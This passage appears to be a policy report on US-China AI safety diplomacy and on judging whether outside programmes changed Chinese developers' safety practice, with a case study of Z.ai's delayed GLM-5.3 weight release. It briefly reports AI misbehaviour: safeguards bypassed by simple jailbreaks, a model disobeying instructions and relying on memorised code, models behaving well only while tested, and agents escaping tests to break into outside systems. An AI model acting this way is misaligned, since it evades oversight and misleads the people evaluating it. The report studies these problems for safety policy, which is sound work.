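China led a major recent effort to write rules for biologists, proposing a model code of conduct to the members of the biological weapons treaty in the mid-2010s. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies, then developed the code with scientists from about 20 countries and published it as the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021. The ten guidelines cover subjects such as research ethics, training, the publication of risky findings, and the duties of institutions.

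The academies endorsed the guidelines, which was a diplomatic achievement for a text with American and Chinese authors in a year when relations between the two countries were bad. But the treaty's members did not formally adopt the guidelines at their 2022 review conference, and nobody seems to have measured whether any laboratory works differently because of them. China's biosecurity law came into force three months before the guidelines, so any improvement in Chinese laboratories could have come from the law instead.

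Most agreements on AI safety so far are closer to the Tianjin guidelines than to the Asilomar rules. The Tianjin guidelines call for institutions to write their own codes, so a university can comply by adopting a document. The Asilomar rules were more specific, down to which bacterium a biologist should use.

### AI safety from meeting to policy

The table lists the main steps in the AI case, with the official talks between governments left for later.

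| Date | Step | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety, Britain | Western and Chinese scientists ask developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China and the United States, accept that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| March 2024 | Second Dialogue, Beijing | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
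| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies promise safety frameworks with danger limits |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17 Chinese companies make similar promises |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | China gets a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| July 2025 | Risk framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A Chinese document turns red lines into a procedure for developers |
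| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A second full review of the evidence by more than 100 experts |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek's risk policy | A leading Chinese developer refers to the Chinese framework's red lines |

At the International Dialogues, senior scientists and a few officials and executives talk privately for several days and then publish a short statement. In Beijing they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu (now Z.ai), also signed, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments at the summit.

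Engineers need more than a sentence about deception to know what to measure. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework, which sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Whether a model has crossed a line depends on its abilities, who or what might misuse them, and where people use the model. The laboratory then tested models against these lines, so at least one Chinese group had used the idea in practice by 2025.

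DeepSeek's policy came 33 months after the Beijing statement. Haas would predict this sequence, in which an idea passes from an international meeting to domestic experts and then to a company. But the meeting may have made little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published danger limits before March 2024, Chinese researchers read those documents, and DeepSeek might have copied the idea directly. The reference in its policy at least shows that DeepSeek found the Chinese version more useful to cite.

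The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, gives countries a shared summary of research on what AI models can do and which safeguards work, and leaves policy to governments. Countries including China nominated experts to its advisory panel. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, so it has less common support than the first edition did, but Chinese officials may find it easier to quote.

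Chinese policy experts do use the *International AI Safety Report*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) describes an essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published on the first day of President Trump's visit in May 2026. The essay cited the report as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing quickly, and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. An official who would distrust the same claim from an American company can accept it from a panel with Chinese members. Several more steps are still needed before a citation in an essay, or in TC260's framework, leads a developer to run a test.

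### The Seoul and Chinese commitments compared

Britain and South Korea, which organised the Seoul summit, had approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but most stayed away. Seven months after the summit CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, announced the Chinese commitments, with DeepSeek among the signatories. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares these with the Seoul commitments, finds some identical language, and concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese version.

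| Point | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Attack models in tests to find severe threats |
| Danger limits | Set limits in advance, and don't develop or release a model whose risks can't be kept below them | No such limits |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and report on capabilities and risks | Report on capabilities and limitations, with no comparable deadline |
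| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Set up safety teams or similar structures |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Broader duties to protect data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take suitable safety measures in open-source projects |

The Chinese text omits the only clause in the Seoul text that could stop a release, and would be better with it. Singer suggests the reason is that the government was promoting AI for economic growth and did not want to seem about to regulate it heavily, as it had regulated technology companies a few years earlier. The Seoul text would be better with the Chinese text's separate clause on open-source models, where Chinese developers are strongest and mistakes are hardest to undo.

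Singer argues that a Chinese version was written, even though companies could have signed the original, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. This will frustrate foreign organisations that want credit for their ideas, but those that care about safety practice should probably welcome a local version and help improve it.

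The domestic version is also more likely to become law. The ministry guides the industry alliance behind it, and Singer notes that a pledge the alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Who kept the promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework by a certain date. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. At the end of 2025, METR's collection of safety frameworks contained 12, all from companies that had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most nine companies wrote one because of it.

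Of the nine, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates are the clearest successes outside the United States. Naver published its framework in June 2024, about a month after the Seoul summit, and G42 published its own around the February 2025 deadline. Another Abu Dhabi signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, was not in METR's collection, and neither were France's Mistral or the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The same promise had different results even within the United Arab Emirates, so something about each company, such as foreign customers or an executive who cared, presumably mattered too.

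It's much harder to say which companies kept the Chinese commitments. A company that promised to test its models and be open about them, without saying when or how, can nearly always claim to have done so. SemiAnalysis found so few published safety results that the promise of openness probably changed little, although many of the models it counted are older than the promise.

DeepSeek is a partial exception. In September 2025, nine months after signing the Chinese commitments, it published safety results for R1, which it had released in January. Its December 2026 policy includes limits on release that those commitments do not contain. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul text but is now closer to it than Zhipu, a signatory, was in late 2025, so signatures are a poor guide to which developers will change.

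### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best example of an epistemic community gaining a formal position. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to attend the Bletchley summit and to sign an American non-profit's statement on the risk of extinction from AI made the subject more respectable in China. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, the group built a Chinese equivalent that suited domestic politics and launched it during the Paris summit in February 2025.

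It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its contact details are at Tsinghua. The leading figures are Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. They have the kind of access to political leaders that made Pugwash useful.

But the association mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found little sign that it would test models or perform other domestic functions, although some of its members do. They think the government backed it largely to gain a seat in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the higher priority. They also mention a speech by Xi Jinping that suggests the association may be influencing the leadership. Both could be true, since a body that a government creates for show can still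 give capable people a platform.

A foreign institute can use the association to find out whom to invite, but not to reach developers directly, because its network consists of universities and research bodies and doesn't include the companies that release the most widely used models. A visitor who wants to discuss a release decision should ask the association for an introduction to the people who make such decisions.

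### Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Track II dialogues continued while the U.S. and Chinese governments were not talking. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). More than 30 people, including former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, attended a meeting in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and used case studies to compare what each side means by "loss of control".

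Spending a weekend on terminology is a useful part of expert dialogue because an incident report is worthless if the recipient misunderstands it. An American might call it loss of control when a model copies itself to another server, while a Chinese official might reserve the term for a system that nobody can switch off. If the American then reported a self-copying model as a loss of control, officials in Beijing could panic or not react at all.

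Some visits have a narrower purpose. About two weeks before the Beijing summit of May 2026, three American researchers went to China to argue that loss of control over AI threatens both countries. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stress that they did not represent their government, so they could explore ideas without committing anyone to them.

Ideas from these circles have appeared in official agreements. On May 12, 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed narrow cooperation in areas such as safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her government agreed to an incident channel with the United States four months later. The idea was not hers alone, as Washington and Moscow have had a crisis hotline since 1963. The dialogue may have helped by ensuring that experts on both sides already considered an incident channel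 reasonable when the leaders wanted something to announce.

### The official dialogue

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they made little progress because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese side sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China saw the meeting partly as a way to stabilise relations, as climate talks had once been, while the United States saw it as a specialised discussion of risk. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with preparing that agreement, but the governments then had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

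In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks within four to eight weeks, but they took longer. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, they formally established a dialogue and agreed to set up the incident channel.

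The two governments gave slightly different timing for their next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying it would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026". Neither official text identifies the officials who would attend.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the item on the official agenda most relevant to developers' work.

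Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention a round of the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

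The next day Bessent described the most concrete result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action and that AI should not be allowed to take one autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but "major" is undefined and the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said America's best defence was to stay ahead.

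It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. By early December, neither government had announced a separate meeting of officials or experts, published an agenda or list of participants, or said that the incident channel was working. Nothing public suggests that they exchanged testing methods. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

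The Shenzhen meeting therefore settled a principle about weapons but did not change developers' safety practices. Washington had tightened its export controls on chips again three days earlier, adding to the grievance that Chinese officials had gone to Geneva to raise.

### The charge that talking replaces acting

Critics say these dialogues produce little beyond statements, and plenty of evidence supports that view. Most Chinese models still have no published safety test at launch, despite five red lines, two sets of company promises and three summits in 2026. Even the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, which argues in favour of the talks, describes the recent history of official engagement as mostly frustration.

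They also worry that meetings give cover to those who lag on safety. A company that signs a pledge looks responsible and may face less pressure to test its models. A government can point to a dialogue when its own experts ask for regulation. If one side also regards the meeting as a sign of good relations, as Geopolitechs says China did with the Geneva talks, holding it counts as a success even without a result. The Soviet scientists at Asilomar also provided a kind of cover, whatever they knew.

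A pledge protects a company from criticism less when outsiders can easily see that the company has broken it. Zhipu's signature at Seoul did not protect it for long, because the pledge had a deadline and researchers noticed when no framework appeared. A vague promise offers better protection. This is a better argument for demanding precise commitments than for having none, since without a pledge researchers would have had no breach to notice.

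Defenders of the talks answer that contact has to exist before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes that case for the two governments, and the history of nuclear laboratory exchanges supports it. But regular talks about crises mostly help officials respond to one. They might keep officials from mistaking an escaped Chinese model for a deliberate attack, which would be very valuable, without making an escape less likely.

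Time is a more serious difficulty. Pugwash took fifteen years to contribute to a treaty, and the red lines took almost three to reach DeepSeek's policy. Moonshot released three major versions of Kimi in 2026 alone. Experts who need three years to agree on a danger limit will be discussing models that nobody uses any more. The scientists at Asilomar avoided this problem because they had already paused the risky experiments and had a strong interest in agreeing quickly so they could resume work. AI developers have not paused, and they lose nothing if agreement is delayed.

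Dialogue also depends on who sets the terms. AI Safety in China summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants China and the United States to exchange testing methods and incident reports. She says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, and warns against using AI safety as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. American hosts who ask Chinese participants to sign a finished standard are likely to get little more than a polite statement.

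A more useful meeting would start from a problem both sides share, such as the relative danger limit in the policies of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The organisers could invite ten people who have a say in releases at developers in China, the United States, France and South Korea, and two or three scientists whom their governments consult. Before the meeting, each company would run the same public hacking test on a model it had already released. The participants would then have two days to agree on a fixed score above which a developer should not publish weights without further safeguards.

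The participants would probably fail to agree on the number at first, and the reasons would be informative. For example, one company may have let its model attempt each task ten times and another only once. If they did agree, each participant would take the number back to their company and report six months later whether the company had used it in a release decision. The organisers would publish which companies had reported back. A company could still refuse without punishment, but it could no longer cite the meeting as proof that it had acted.

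## Judging whether practice changed, and what changed it

Suppose two companies report, six months after attending a meeting on danger limits, that they used the agreed score in a release decision. The meeting may have led to this, as the organisers will want to tell their funder, but both companies might have set a limit anyway because a regulator had asked for one or a competitor had just published its own.

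Attribution means working out what caused an observed change in practice. Anyone reporting to a funder or a minister has to show that the developer now does something it did not do at the baseline, and that it would not have done so, or not as soon, without the programme. The second is much harder to show, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise.

### Six explanations for one improvement

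Each possible cause of an improvement should leave different traces:

- The developer's government required the change, or let companies know that it soon would. Other companies in the same country should then change at about the same time.
- The change pays, because customers want it or it makes good publicity. The developer should then advertise it, and drop it if it starts to cost sales.
- Something went wrong at the developer, or a test result alarmed its staff. The change should then address that particular problem.
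- The developer fears foreign sanctions. It should then do most where foreign officials can see it.
- The developer copied a competitor. Its wording and the order of its steps should resemble the competitor's.
- The programme worked. Developers it reached should then change more than those it did not reach, and in the way it recommended.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If a regulator gives developers a reason to change and a free tool makes the change possible, the change may depend on both. The evaluator therefore only has to judge whether the change would have happened without the programme, not identify a single cause.

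### Five tests of a claim

Timing is the easiest test. A cause has to come before the decision to change practice, which may have been made well before it was announced. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules out a claim but passing it proves little. For example, Soviet weapons had coded locks after the United States described such locks, but nobody has shown that the description was the reason. In Chinese aviation, Boeing's free courses and the FAA's public ratings began within months of each other, so timing can't separate their effects.

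Borrowed wording can be much stronger evidence. Any two companies might write "assess risks before release", but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual number of attempts per task independently. An organiser can include a few arbitrary, harmless details like that in a testing method and look for them later. Van Evera would call a match a "smoking gun", meaning strong evidence that the company borrowed from the method. The lack of a match is only weak evidence against borrowing, because companies rewrite what they borrow, especially from a foreign source.

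Testimony from people at the developer is useful but easy to distort. A former fellow may exaggerate a programme's influence out of gratitude, and a Chinese manager may have good reasons to hide it. Before mentioning the programme, the interviewer should ask how the company came to run a test. A dated memo that proposes the test and cites the programme's method is better evidence than anyone's memory.

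Comparison with developers that the programme did not reach shows what would probably have happened without it. Suppose an evaluator scores the six components of safety practice from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 12. If the developers in a programme rise from an average of 3 to 6 while similar developers outside it rise from 3 to 5, the estimated effect is one point, not three:

(6 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 1

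This estimate will be too high if the developers that joined were already the keenest to improve, and too low if the others learned from them or downloaded the same free tools. If eight developers want a visit and the organisers can manage only four this year, choosing the four at random solves the first problem. If the visits had no effect and exactly four of the eight then adopted the practice, the chance that those were the four visited would be 1 in 70.

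The last test is whether the developer repeats the practice at its next release, preferably after the programme has ended, because a single careful launch may have depended on one engineer or a light workload that month.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai (Zhipu) announced its GLM-5.3 model on August 14, 2026, and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability that the British and American institutes had used on Kimi K3. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4 per cent, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

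Both GLM versions use the same base model, so the gain came entirely from later training. Part of the gain was deliberate, since Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's ability to turn those vulnerabilities into attacks grew more than Z.ai had intended.

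Z.ai said it needed the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, according to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

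The delay itself was less unusual. Moonshot had planned a gap of up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and TensorFeed reports that GLM-5.2 also reached subscribers first, with the weights promised for the following week. Access during the two weeks was also wider than the talk of selected security partners suggests, because Z.ai held back only the weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported on launch day that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, could already use the model.

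### What the partners tested, and what the delay achieved

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used the model to look for flaws in real software. Four days after the launch, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) counted 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on Z.ai's public register, with 1,097 rated critical or high. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56 per cent of the findings. Only 53 were public, so outsiders could check very few. Z.ai credited the findings to its GLM models in general, so older versions may have contributed.

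This work helps defenders, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses to help a criminal. The total had passed 2,400 by launch day, so most of the work came before the two-week delay. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, as promised. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) discussed the accompanying model card and concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay achieved.

Later tests of the model are not encouraging. The security company Irregular ran the official weights through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques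 that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is consistent with Irregular's. Japan's AI safety institute confirmed the rise in capability, finding that the model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The two-week delay may still have improved something. To find out, a partner would have had to run the same refusal test on the model at its start and end, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

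Z.ai also changed its licence from the permissive MIT licence it used for GLM-5.2. Under the new licence, companies that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement affects only a few very large cloud companies, which also compete with Z.ai to host its models. It doesn't apply to a hacker who runs the model on his own computers.

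It is too early to know whether Z.ai will repeat the delay, because it had apparently not released another flagship by early December. It released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash as open weights on August 27, after a period on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and does not appear to have announced a safety delay for it. But the smaller model may be less dangerous, and it came out a day before the large one, so it is weak evidence of whether Z.ai will delay future releases.

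So the practice changed modestly. Z.ai publicly accepted that a model's hacking ability can be a reason to delay releasing its weights. In the baseline table used for DeepSeek, that might raise "staged release" from 0 to 1, but the score for safeguards would hardly change.

### Beijing's talks on export limits

Chinese regulation is a serious rival explanation because officials were discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models when Z.ai made its decision. The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks in June 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but officials had decided nothing. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on July 8 that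 policy analysts were warning that a regulatory shift might be imminent.

No rule required the delay, so compliance can't explain it. Z.ai could have been trying to show officials that developers can manage the risk themselves, which would be a good reason to publicize the delay widely.

The way Z.ai released the weights fits this only in part. Some of the officials' concerns had little to do with hackers. China AI Dispatch describes discussions of making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology a national security offence, and argues that Beijing wanted to control technology that the rest of the world had begun to depend on. A company worried about that would have kept foreigners out or asked them to register, but Z.ai let anyone in the world download the weights after two weeks. What Z.ai did is closer to the "tiered governance" system that the Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may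 introduce to balance the risks of open weights.

The draft export restrictions of October 2026 cannot explain the August delay, because they came two months after it. Concordia AI wrote that the new controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases, so Chinese developers still have release decisions to make. But evaluators will now find it harder to separate the effect of foreign influence on those decisions from the effect of Chinese law.

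### The example of American laboratories

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. Z.ai's launch had the same main elements: selected partners, a count of vulnerabilities found and a promise to widen access gradually. Baptista and Chen noticed that its wording echoed Anthropic's, and Wagner called the plan a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

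Z.ai's restriction on the weights lasted two weeks, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to the American approach and argued that small security teams should have such tools too. It seems to have copied the way Anthropic introduced a dangerous model, but not to have accepted Anthropic's reason for keeping that model closed.

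This would count as a success for influence by example, but not for any particular programme, because Anthropic designed Glasswing to protect software and nobody funded it to change Chinese practice.

### Money, incidents and fear of sanctions

Z.ai had commercial reasons to talk about danger. KrASIA quotes its co-founder Tang Jie describing the model as "ready for cyber defense", and the company launched a code-scanning service the same day. According to Interconnects, benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price. While the weights were unavailable, no other company could host the model, so everyone who wanted to use it had to get access from Z.ai. But Z.ai also had a commercial reason to keep the delay short. Tech Policy Press explains that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention that helps them attract investors and staff.

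No incident at Z.ai is publicly known. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts a series of cases in the weeks before the launch in which other developers' AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems. One was good publicity for Z.ai, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to deal with an attack by an OpenAI agent. The new model's test results are a more likely trigger than any of these incidents. KIberblick reports that, according to Z.ai, the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected.

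American threats were also in the news. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reported on July 28 that Kimi K3 had reopened the debate in Washington about restricting open-weight models. But the US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so Zhipu had less left to fear than Moonshot or DeepSeek. A worldwide release after a short delay would also have done little to reassure American officials.

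### Foreign tests as the channel under review

An evaluator judging whether published foreign tests caused the delay would find the dates consistent with that explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 the same month, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23.

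Z.ai may also have borrowed a figure from the joint assessment. Its comparison included a score of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the same figure that newspapers had reported from the assessment, though both may have used another public source. The score measures how well a model attacks and is not evidence of why Z.ai delayed the weights.

The main evidence against the tests having caused GLM-5.3's delay is that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights despite the joint assessment. If published tests were enough to make a Chinese developer wait, Moonshot should have been the first to wait. The institutes had also criticised weak safeguards, and GLM-5.3's were still weak after the delay.

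### An illustration with likelihood ratios

One way to weigh such evidence is with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if a cause mattered, divided by the chance of seeing it if the cause did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the cause mattered, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it did not. Suppose the delay had a 60 per cent chance of following foreign tests so soon if the tests mattered, and still a 40 per cent chance if they did not, because institutes often test Chinese models. The ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5.

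The evaluator combines the evidence by multiplying the starting odds by each ratio. In the table, every cause starts with a 20 per cent chance of having been necessary for the delay, or odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

| Possible cause | Timing | Wording and form | Stated reasons | Comparison with Moonshot | Combined ratio | Chance it was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
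| Domestic regulation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Commercial motives | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Z.ai's own incidents or test results | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Fear of sanctions | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 21% |
| Imitation of American laboratories | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Published foreign tests | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 15% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because several causes could have been necessary together. An alarming test result might have given Z.ai the reason to wait, and Glasswing might have provided a model of how to do it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored much lower on ExploitBench and Moonshot did not wait, which supports the view that test results mattered. Z.ai's stated reasons get a ratio of only 2 because a company would probably cite safety whatever its real motive.

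The method has two weaknesses. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the wording and the stated reasons both come from Z.ai's announcement. The result also depends heavily on the starting point, so an evaluator who began at 50 per cent for foreign tests would end at 42 per cent, not 15. Writing the numbers down at least lets a sceptical colleague see which one to dispute.

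It also shows what evidence to look for next. A dated memo in which Z.ai's staff cited the CAISI assessment as a reason to wait might have a likelihood ratio of 20. That would raise the chance that foreign tests were the cause from 15 to 78 per cent, so a single interview with the right person could be more useful than another month of comparing dates.

On current evidence, an official could fairly tell a minister that Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights for safety reasons, apparently a first for a Chinese developer, and that the example of American laboratories probably contributed. The official should add that there is no good evidence that government tests contributed, and that the released model was still easy to misuse.

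### How apparent success misleads

A company can publish a safety framework and never let it affect a launch, so publication alone doesn't show that practice changed. DeepSeek has a detailed policy, but no decision made under it is public. Z.ai missed the deadline for the framework it had promised at Seoul, but later delayed GLM-5.3. An evaluator should ask the developer to name a release that its framework delayed or changed, and treat the framework as a promise until it can. Z.ai's licence should also be treated as a promise for now, because no hosting company is publicly known to have gone through the security review.

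Better test results can mislead as well. Models that recognise a safety test may behave well only while it lasts, and Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3. When the researchers asked the model to find flaws they had planted in open-source code, it drew on memorised copies of the code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. In a separate test, it repeatedly output memorised code after they told it not to. An evaluator who had checked only the answers would have overestimated its skill at finding new flaws and missed that it was disobeying instructions. A programme should therefore have somebody read a sample of the transcripts.

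Practice can also lapse when contact ends, as NTI's finding about nuclear security after the summits suggests. Most programmes write their final report while contact continues, when practice is likely to look its best. A funder can set money aside to check practice again at the developer's first major release after the programme closes, which costs little if the model is open-weight.

### The channels compared

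The table applies these standards to the six channels, using the five steps from learning of a practice to keeping it up. "Strength of evidence" means how well the case shows that the channel caused the change in practice. This evidence can be weak even when the change itself is well documented.

| Channel | Strongest case in AI | Strongest case elsewhere | Step it helped | Time to effect | Strength of evidence |
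|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tools | DeepSeek and Alibaba reported results on public American benchmarks | Let's Encrypt: encrypted page loads rose from 39 to 81 per cent | Ability | Months for benchmarks, about four years for the web | AI: good for use, weak for release decisions. Elsewhere: fairly good, though browsers and search engines also pushed |
| Published tests | Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training after foreign tests of K3 | US trafficking ratings: more countries made trafficking a crime | Reason | About three months in AI, if the tests were the cause; longer for national laws | AI: weak. Elsewhere: fairly good, but backed by a threat to aid |
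| Peer review and operator training | No public case between companies in rival countries | IAEA missions: nuclear plants resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of findings | Ability and keeping it up | About 18 months | AI: none. Elsewhere: good for acting on advice, weak for preventing accidents |
| Standards carried by trade | Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework after the EU code | EU data protection law: websites outside its reach also cut links to outside technology companies | Reason | Two months for the framework, six for the websites | AI: moderate for documents, weak for testing. Elsewhere: fairly good |
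| Movement of people | Returnees lead some laboratories, but no change in safety practice has been traced to them | Five Chinese scientists trained in the United States set up their country's nuclear safeguards | Ability | About ten years | AI: very weak. Elsewhere: moderate, mostly from one participant's account |
| Scientific exchange and dialogue | Naver and G42 published frameworks after the Seoul summit | Asilomar: laboratories in several countries adopted containment rules | Learning, and reason where funders enforced the rules | One to nine months for the frameworks, 16 months for the first American rules | AI: fairly good for documents, weak for testing. Elsewhere: good, but American funders could withdraw grants |
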